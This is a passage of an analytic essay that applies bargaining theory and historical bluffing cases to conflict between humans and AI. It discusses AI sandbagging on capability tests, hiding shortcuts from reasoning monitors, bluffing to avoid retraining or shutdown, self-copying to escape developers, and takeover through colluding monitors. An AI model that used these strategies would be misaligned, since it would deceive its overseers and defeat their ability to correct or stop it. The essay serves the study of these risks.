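The two sides can find a war hard to predict and still agree on the odds. For example, both could put the AI's chance of winning at about half. Goldstein accepts this but gives three reasons why they might disagree.

Humans and AI may analyze evidence in different ways, though this may be less true of language models, which learn largely from human writing. Payne's models reasoned about credibility and escalation much as Thomas Schelling did, and they made some familiar human mistakes. In several games, a model identified signs that its rival might escalate but still predicted restraint.

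Human overconfidence could also lead to war. Many people doubt that an AI could ever be more than an obedient tool, and Goldstein expects some of them to treat human victory as certain. If an AI's real chance of winning were 0.3 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, people certain of victory would offer it at most 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 it could expect from war.

MacArthur underestimated China in 1950, but the British overestimated German bombing and the Americans overestimated Soviet missiles. These cases give us good reason to expect that humans will misjudge AI, but they don't show that humans will usually be overconfident.

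The third reason is bluffing, which Goldstein discusses only briefly. He argues that each side has an incentive to bluff, and that bluffs may have more effect when there is already so much uncertainty. But "more effect" could mean that bluffers win more concessions or that bluffing causes more wars, and these outcomes require different conditions.

### How human beliefs change the game

In the game with one demand, let A be an AI and B be humanity. With the payoffs used earlier, humans concede if they think more than 80 percent of demands come from a strong AI. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 disputes for different starting beliefs, assuming those beliefs are correct.

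| Humans' belief that the AI is strong | How often a weak AI bluffs | Wars | Successful bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 time in 16 | 160 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 time in 4 | 400 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 7 times in 12 | 560 | 35 |
| 0.85 | Every time | 0 | 150 |

At 0.85, humans would get 0.275 on average by resisting (0.7 − 0.5 × 0.85) and 0.3 by conceding, so they always concede and every weak AI bluffs successfully. At 0.2, a weak AI can bluff only one time in sixteen, because humans would resist every demand if it bluffed more often.

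As in the original game, bluffing gains a weak AI nothing on average in the first three rows. Uncertainty in those rows mainly causes war, which becomes more common as humans grow more convinced that the AI is strong, until they are convinced enough to concede. Goldstein's claim is therefore easier to defend if it means that bluffing could cause more wars. Bluffs win large concessions only if humans already believe that the AI is probably strong.

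Mistaken beliefs would make things worse. If humans put the chance that an AI was strong at 0.85 when it was really 0.2, they would concede to 800 bluffers in every 1,000 disputes. If they put it at 0.2 when it was really 0.85, they would resist 80 percent of the 850 demands from strong AIs and fight 680 wars, when conceding would have been better for them each time.

How convincing a bluff must be also depends on how bad humans think a war would be. If they expected to lose more than 1.6 times the value of the prize, they would concede even if they thought the AI had only a 20 percent chance of being strong.

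Goldstein recommends better tests of abilities relevant to war, more research into how models work internally, and war games involving AI. The game supports investing in measurement even if the measurements often fail. With a starting belief of 0.5, learning the AI's true strength half the time cut the probability of war from 0.4 to 0.15.

### Growth that stays hidden

Germany hid its rearmament while its rivals could still stop it. An AI could similarly perform badly on purpose on tests of dangerous abilities, so that its developers kept improving it and giving it more access until they could no longer restrict it. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

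To hide its growth this way, an AI would need to recognize the tests, control how badly it did on them, and care more about its later freedom than about doing well now. It would also have to keep up the deception through further training, and its developers would have to fail to notice those abilities in everyday use.

Foreign governments knew about much of Germany's rearmament, but the secrecy made it easier for reluctant officials to do nothing. A company about to release a profitable model might likewise be slow to investigate a suspiciously low score.

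Some evidence suggests that models can control their scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on a broad exam, then told them to aim for specific lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbagging. But the researchers had asked for lower scores, so the experiment doesn't show that models would underperform without being told to.

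Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to show, because researchers may not know how well the model could have done. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a model harmless tasks, sometimes with a note presenting them as part of a test of dangerous abilities. If the model does worse with the note, researchers have evidence of sandbagging without knowing its full ability. In one version, the model is also told to avoid being judged dangerous. A drop in performance in that version would show that the method can catch a model told to sandbag. The same drop in a model that nobody had told or trained to hide anything would be much better evidence of strategic concealment.

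*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies a different kind of sandbagging, in which a model holds back on work that affects safety. The researchers again built in the behavior deliberately, training models to leave out hard-to-find flaws when checking code for security problems. This can be difficult to notice because whoever checks the model's work often has no list of correct answers and may be less capable than the model. The danger is that humans overestimate their own defenses.

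Developers can also look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out while it works, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without this pressure on the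 reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

The comparison is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote. It doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because penalizing certain statements in training can make them rarer without the model planning to hide the truth. The run was also small, Google did not use it for any released model, and it concerned how the model did its tasks rather than how capable it was. But it shows that developers can lose evidence they would need to detect concealment while the model appears to be behaving better.

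### Strength the AI does not have

An AI system bluffing as Khrushchev did about his missiles would claim it could do serious damage, such as shutting down a power grid, and demand something in return for not doing it. It might ask its developers not to retrain it or switch it off. The bluff would work best if people already found the claim plausible, could not check it quickly, and could not easily take back what they had given up.

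To show that an AI system had bluffed, investigators would need a demand based on a claimed ability, proof that the system lacked that ability, and some sign that it knew it did. The last part matters because language models often misstate their abilities by mistake.

Payne's simulations are the closest evidence, though they concern resolve, not capability. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a player announced a move and privately chose its real one, which could differ. The announced and real moves matched about 70 percent of the time on average.

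Claude Sonnet 4 hid its intentions more often than it bluffed. When it chose fairly mild moves, they matched what it had announced 84 percent of the time and fell short 13 percent of the time. At the middle level, which reached into nuclear threats, it did more than it had announced 70 percent of the time and less only 3 percent of the time. At the highest level, it never did less than it had announced. This pattern looks more like China concealing its troops in Korea in the autumn of 1950 than like Khrushchev exaggerating his missile force.

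GPT-5.2, by contrast, sometimes threatened more than it then did. In one game its rival, Gemini 3 Flash, noticed this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. On that turn GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation. Either way, its earlier empty threats had made its rival less ready for a real attack.

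Threats won little in these games. The rival de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves, which included both threats and attacks. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them.

The game encouraged deception by having players make a public announcement and a private choice on every turn. The models were also playing characters, one of whom the instructions described as unpredictable. All three models were well behind the best available by late 2026. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make models more restrained. The simulations show that language models can say one thing and do another to gain an advantage in a contest, but not that a model would exaggerate its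 abilities to real people to pursue its own goals.

### Observers with their own reasons

Most of the exaggeration in the missile gap came from Americans, not from Khrushchev. People could similarly overrate or underrate an AI even if the AI did nothing to mislead them. A developer gains if customers and investors think its model is powerful, but it may face restrictions if regulators think the model is dangerous. It could therefore exaggerate how useful its model is and play down how much harm the model could do.

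A developer could also hide a model's abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that someone might deliberately train a model to do badly on safety tests. A low score would then be deceptive even though the model had no strategy of its own. Political leaders might have reasons to exaggerate. Goldstein suggests that they could blame AI for economic problems and even start a conflict to distract voters.

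Foreign governments are another audience. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the possibility that American AI will give the United States overwhelming power over other countries. They aren't sure this is technically possible, but they argue that a rival that fears it could attack preventively anyway. They also cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that could beat any human at the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest are writing about conflict between states, but their argument suggests that a company that exaggerates its progress could endanger its own country.

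An estimate that stays high or low while the evidence against it grows, as the Air Force's did during the missile gap, is better evidence of bias than the forecaster's interest in the result. Interest alone isn't enough, because the Army and Navy had an interest in low forecasts and theirs were the most accurate. To test for this bias in AI forecasts, forecasters would have to say in advance which abilities they expected, by what date, and what result would change their minds.

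### An ability that nobody can rule out

Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons. Similarly, a harmless AI or an honest developer could be unable to prove that the AI lacks a dangerous ability. This can happen without any deception if the tests are poor enough to miss such an ability.

Anthropic wrote in its *2025 pilot risk report* that it was not highly confident that its tests of a model's capacity for sabotage had brought out the model's full abilities.

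Taylor and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well investigators can tell concealment from weakness. One team prepared five models. It had trained two to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on some tests unless they were given a password, which let the researchers confirm afterwards that the abilities were there. The other three were harmless, though the team could give them odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

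The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and labeled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

Taylor and colleagues emphasize that one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often such an investigation would fail. But the first round illustrates the difficulty Iraq faced. The investigators suspected a larger share of the harmless models than of the deceptive ones, so an outsider could not use an accusation to judge whether a model was hiding something.

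The investigators were much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were hiding them. Training each sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding anything.

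This method may work less well on an AI that sandbags for its own reasons. The researchers had built the underperformance into their models, and they warn that built-in underperformance may be easier to remove. The training examples also came from a stronger model. The most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to learn from, so human experts might have to write its examples. The researchers used tests with clear right answers, but for some dangerous abilities, no expert may know the right answer.

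If a method like this reliably brought out a dangerous ability in models known to have it, but repeatedly failed to find it in a new model, that would be good evidence that the new model lacked it. A low score alone would be weak evidence, even if the model was doing its best.

### When humans misstate their strength

Humans could also bluff an AI. They could falsely claim that their monitoring would catch any misbehavior, or that they could shut a system down everywhere at once. Like other bluffs, this would work only if the AI couldn't check. It could deter an AI that was unsure of its chances, but it would be dangerous if the humans came to rely on a control they didn't have.

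Humans could also hide strength, for example by keeping some of their monitoring secret. This might let them catch an AI that thought nobody was watching, but monitoring can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it. The United States faced the same tradeoff when it kept quiet about its ability to track Soviet submarines.

Researchers already give models false information in experiments. The test of dangerous abilities in *Propensities Please* is fictional, and the researchers also train models to believe it is real. This is a reasonable way to find out how a model behaves when it thinks the stakes are high. But Anne Sartori's theory of reputations for honesty suggests that a model that had learned such information is often false would have less reason to believe true information, including a sincere warning or an offer its developers meant to keep.

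Researchers could measure this harm by checking whether models that know about such experiments respond less to true statements from the people testing them. If so, people who truthfully warn an AI that they can shut it down might have to do so because it does not believe them.

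## Where the comparison with states breaks down

Developers can copy an AI and retrain it, which no government could do to Hitler or Khrushchev. AI systems also differ from states in other ways, and each difference affects a different lesson from the historical cases.

### Access

Developers' access to their own models is the difference that most weakens the lesson of Iraq. UN inspectors could only search for weapons, and finding none didn't settle whether Iraq had hidden them. Developers can also try to bring out a hidden ability by training the model, and in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct answer was enough. In the game with one demand, a weak A stopped bluffing once B's intelligence service had a more than 80 percent chance of discovering A's strength. Developers might be able to discover their own models' strength that often.

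But the training worked only when it used the same kind of test on which the model was sandbagging, so developers have to suspect the right kind of test. Taylor and colleagues also tried simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also flagged harmless habits such as using double negatives.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a limit on tests that only observe a model's behavior. A model that can detect every difference its evaluator can detect can behave exactly like a weaker model, and the evaluator then can't tell the two models apart. Harder questions don't help. But the proof requires a perfect imitation and does not cover evaluators who look inside the model.

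Humans also have this access only while they control the AI. An AI preparing to fight would probably first try to get copies of itself out of its developers' reach. The developers could still study the copies they had kept, but they would learn little about what money, weapons or allies the escaped copies had acquired. Humans would then be about as badly informed about the AI's strength as rival governments are about each other's.

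### Self-knowledge

Khrushchev knew he didn't have the missiles he claimed, but an AI might sincerely believe a false claim about its strength. In *AI Deception* (2025), a bluff is a deliberate exaggeration, so this claim would not be one.

Current models often overestimate their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The researchers then offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure, using tasks chosen so that each model could solve about half. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Some models learned to turn down more contracts after failing, though they still estimated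 that they would succeed more than half the time.

The problem persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that the least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate on one set of tasks by 13 percentage points, and the most overconfident by 38. Models can misjudge even work they have finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model estimated its success rate at 77 percent when it was 22 percent.

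An overconfident AI could cause a war without bluffing. If it overestimated its chances of winning, it could reject even the best offer that humans who knew the true odds would make. This is closer to Russia's misjudgment of Japan in 1904 than to Khrushchev's boasts. A penalty for lying would not prevent such a war, because the AI would think it was telling the truth.

Poor self-knowledge also makes sandbagging harder. Suppose a model wants to score 50 on a test of 100 questions. It thinks it can solve 80 of them but can solve only 60 of those. It deliberately fails 30 of the 80 and tries the other 50, but gets only about 38 right. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

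Models also seem to be poor at predicting their own resolve. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of how they would behave in situations such as being pressed to lie with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior just as well. Their answers about themselves were also more flattering. Even a sincere statement that an AI would or wouldn't fight might therefore be poor evidence of what it would do.

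States also misjudge their own strength, though less than AI models do. Hitler, for example, was misled by his own technical staff's display of unfinished aircraft at Rechlin. The gap could shrink as models get better at predicting their own success.

### Repetition

Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) models reputations for honesty in an infinitely repeated game. Its theory works only if governments expect to deal with each other again. A decisive war between humans and AI would remove the penalty for being caught bluffing, because the winner would no longer need the loser to believe what it says.

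In the earlier game, A had to be disbelieved in eight later disputes to cancel the gain from a successful bluff. If each dispute has a one-in-nine chance of being the last, A can expect eight more, just enough to cancel the gain. If the chance is one in four, A can expect only three, and the penalty cancels less than half of the gain.

Humans and AI systems will have a huge number of small dealings before any large one, and these could give an AI a record of honesty or dishonesty. But an AI that expected one decisive conflict could gain by being honest until then, because people would be more likely to believe it when it lied in that conflict. The historical evidence on reputation is therefore a better guide to everyday dealings with AI than to a decisive conflict.

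### Speed

American intelligence took almost four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, to correct its forecasts of Soviet missiles. The correction was still useful because the Soviet force had grown slowly. AI abilities could change far more in four years, especially if AI systems help build their successors, as Goldstein expects.

Rapid growth helps a bluffer, who only needs people to believe a false claim until it becomes true. It also makes honest underestimates more likely. A careful test from last year may have measured a much weaker system than the one humans now face, even if nobody has hidden anything.

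The lesson about preventive attack is also stronger for AI. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps are more dangerous. Some agreements with an AI would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, much as France was after Germany regained the Rhineland.

AI developers know when they are training a new model and can test it before release, whereas the CIA had to guess how many missile factories the Soviets were using. Developers would lose this advantage if AI systems improved themselves without supervision, and they don't have it with models built by another company or country. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow, which would also give developers time to improve their tests.

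### Unity

A state usually has one government that makes threats, and sometimes a public that can punish it for empty ones. An AI side in a conflict might be thousands of copies of one model, or many different systems. Goldstein describes how AIs might begin to organize with strikes against the companies that used them, then make joint decisions through online polls, pool money in cryptocurrencies and punish uncooperative systems with cyberattacks. He adds that they could fight without a government, in something like a civil or guerrilla war.

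Leaders can make a threat more believable by making it publicly, because their public may punish them for backing down. An AI with no public can't use these "audience costs". This difference may not matter much, since Snyder and Borghard found that even democratic publics rarely punish leaders for the empty threat itself. An AI might be able to commit itself in a way no leader can, by letting humans inspect a copy and confirm that it would carry out a threat, but researchers can't yet read a model's plans reliably enough for this.

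Disunity matters more when developers use some AI systems to monitor others. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population in which aligned systems, whose goals include human welfare, leave some resources to humans, while misaligned systems keep everything. Suppose aligned systems give up 20 percent of their resources. If all the monitors were aligned, they would catch half of the misaligned systems and take 80 percent of what those systems had. A misaligned system would then save 20 percent by not sharing but lose 40 percent on average, so misaligned systems would die out if they started out rare. But if they make up half the population, they also make up half the monitors, and their average loss falls to 20 percent, the same as what they save. If their share is any larger, they take over.

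The historical cases offer little guidance on this. The Soviets had a spy with access to American estimates, but they did not supply the analysts who produced them.

### Motive

Developers try to choose an AI's goals and train it to be honest. No rival government did either with Khrushchev. If developers succeeded completely, an AI would tell the truth even when lying would help it, and the bargaining theory of misrepresentation would no longer describe its side of a dispute.

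They may not succeed, and good goals alone might not make an AI open about its strength. Mohseni considers a case in which humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare, each gains by hiding its ability whenever it would lose less by hiding than the expected benefit of being allowed to continue. For example, if continuing is worth 1 to the AI and tests catch concealment 80 percent of the time, the expected benefit is 0.2, so the AI will hide its ability if it loses less than that by doing so. An AI that wants to help people has this incentive too, provided it values continuing, so concealment would not prove that its goals were bad.

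This strengthens the lesson of Iraq, which had less reason to disclose anything once the United States said sanctions would stay even if it disarmed. Mohseni recommends that humans not base the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone. Training might also help by heavily penalizing deception.

### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems pose little danger and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with humans. He thinks the range between these extremes is wide.

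Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose only 0.001 by fighting it. A will accept no share below 0.989, so B can get at most 0.011. Both sides still prefer some settlement to war, but it gives B almost nothing. An AI in A's position also has little reason to bluff, because it can take what it wants.

The limit matters less for concealment, because an AI has the most reason to hide its strength while humans can still stop it. But Goldstein's own argument about sudden jumps in ability suggests that AI systems might not stay in the middle range for long, even if that range is wide.

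Recent models of a much stronger AI differ on how humans would fare. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that no government can punish and that wants zinc owned by humans. It can take a share of their output every year, or take everything at once and leave them little reason to produce more. Suppose taking everything brings it 10 units this year and 2 in each later year, while taking a share brings 5 every year. The AI does better by taking a share if it values next year's zinc at more than 62.5 percent of this year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be that patient. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay people in advance, since it can't steal what they haven't yet made.

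Mohseni is more pessimistic about an AI that doesn't care about people. In Mohseni's model, humans can stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI needs their work or they can do it enough damage. Suppose they need 20 percent of all resources to live as well as before. The AI would lose 15 percent of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 10 percent in a conflict. Together these give them 25 percent leverage, which is enough. But if the AI becomes ten times as productive and they can do no more damage than before, the share they can destroy falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Their leverage is then 16 percent, less than the 20 percent they need.

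The disagreement is mainly about whether human work will stay valuable to the AI. Thompson assumes it will, while Mohseni assumes the AI will eventually stop needing it. They also judge outcomes by different standards. If an AI taxed people heavily but kept them alive and productive, that would meet Thompson's standard of avoiding catastrophe, but it could still fail Mohseni's, which is that people be no worse off than before AI.

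Unequal power also changes which misrepresentations would be useful. On Mohseni's assumptions, humans would gain by exaggerating how much the AI needs them or how badly they could hurt it, and the AI would gain by hiding that it didn't need them while they could still stop it.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) assumes that an AI that tries to take over always succeeds. This is a very strong assumption, and it removes the uncertainty about who would win that made bluffing possible in the historical cases. The AI weighs what it would lose by taking over against the risk that humans will shut it down. If that risk is 1 percent in each period, and the AI values each period's reward 1 percent less than the one before, it will take over if it would lose less than about 49 periods of normal reward by doing so. With a shutdown risk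 of 0.1 percent, the limit falls to about 8 periods. In this model, humans would make a takeover more likely by exaggerating their readiness to shut the AI down, and less likely by exaggerating how much it would lose by taking over.

When one side is certain to be much stronger, the other may care more about that side's intentions than about its strength. Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signaling games to a country that is about to gain overwhelming power through AI. Its rival knows this but doesn't know whether the country will respect its sovereignty afterwards. The stronger country therefore tries to show that it would hold back, whereas the defender in Fearon's games tries to show that it would fight.

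### Learning from a few famous cases

Even if AI systems were just like states, the famous cases would be a weak basis for prediction. Historians know a lot about Khrushchev's bluff because satellites exposed it and Soviet records later confirmed it. Bluffs that nobody discovered are missing from both the history books and the statistics on threats, so the famous cases probably make bluffing look less successful than it was.

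The cases are also less independent than they look. German rearmament, the Rhineland and Munich involved mostly the same governments, and Hitler's success in 1936 affected what he tried in 1938. The missile gap forecasts reused an assumption about Soviet aims from the bomber gap forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from Western governments' rivalries with Germany, the Soviet Union, China and Iraq.

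Leaders have often learned the wrong lessons from such small samples. They usually rely on events from their early adult lives and on the most recent case that seems similar, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001). The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how this affected American decisions about war. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use historical analogies to work out what to do, as well as to justify their policies. (They also use them to sell policies they have chosen for other reasons, as E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out.)

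While deciding whether to send a large force to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote a note to himself: "To give in = another Munich." *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts that his old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him the situations were different. Khong thinks analogies mislead leaders by drawing attention to similarities and hiding differences. The Munich analogy also depends on the untestable claim that British firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler.

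Munich could support opposite policies toward AI. One reading is that humans should refuse an AI's first demand, because concessions encourage more demands. Another is that giving way can buy time, since Britain used the following year to build radar stations and fighters. But delay would help humans only if they gained more from it than the AI did, and we can't learn from Munich whether they would.

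People can also learn the wrong lesson when they misunderstand why a rival surprised them. Robert Jervis wrote in *War and Misperception* that it is often hard to tell afterwards whether leaders misread a rival's motives or its situation, and that they usually blame its motives. After China attacked in November 1950, for example, Americans could conclude that it had always wanted war or that it had felt threatened by an army near its border. If an AI resisted its developers, they might blame its goals when it was mainly reacting to a threat to shut it down.

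### Which inferences survive

The safest inferences are about human judgment, because humans will be on one side of any dispute with AI. In different decades, British planners, French generals and the U.S. Air Force all misjudged rivals in ways that fitted their own fears or interests. Replacing the rival with an AI would not remove those fears and interests, but the cases don't show whether people would overestimate or underestimate an AI.

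Arguments from incentives also hold up fairly well because they don't depend on how many examples we have. An actor that plans ahead has a reason to hide its strength if revealing it brings punishment. Iraq illustrates this, but Mohseni reaches the same conclusion without any historical cases. The argument applies to an AI only if it cares about the punishment and training hasn't made it reliably honest.

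Proving that something doesn't exist is still hard with AI, but less so than with states. Developers who only test a model's behavior face much the same problem as the inspectors in Iraq. Retraining the model may solve this problem for abilities they know to look for, as long as they still control the model.

Predictions about how an AI's bluff would end are much less reliable. Khrushchev's bluff lasted about four years because his rivals needed that long to get good evidence, and he then had to keep dealing with them. Developers might expose an AI's false claim in an afternoon, or they might be unable to check it before a decisive conflict.
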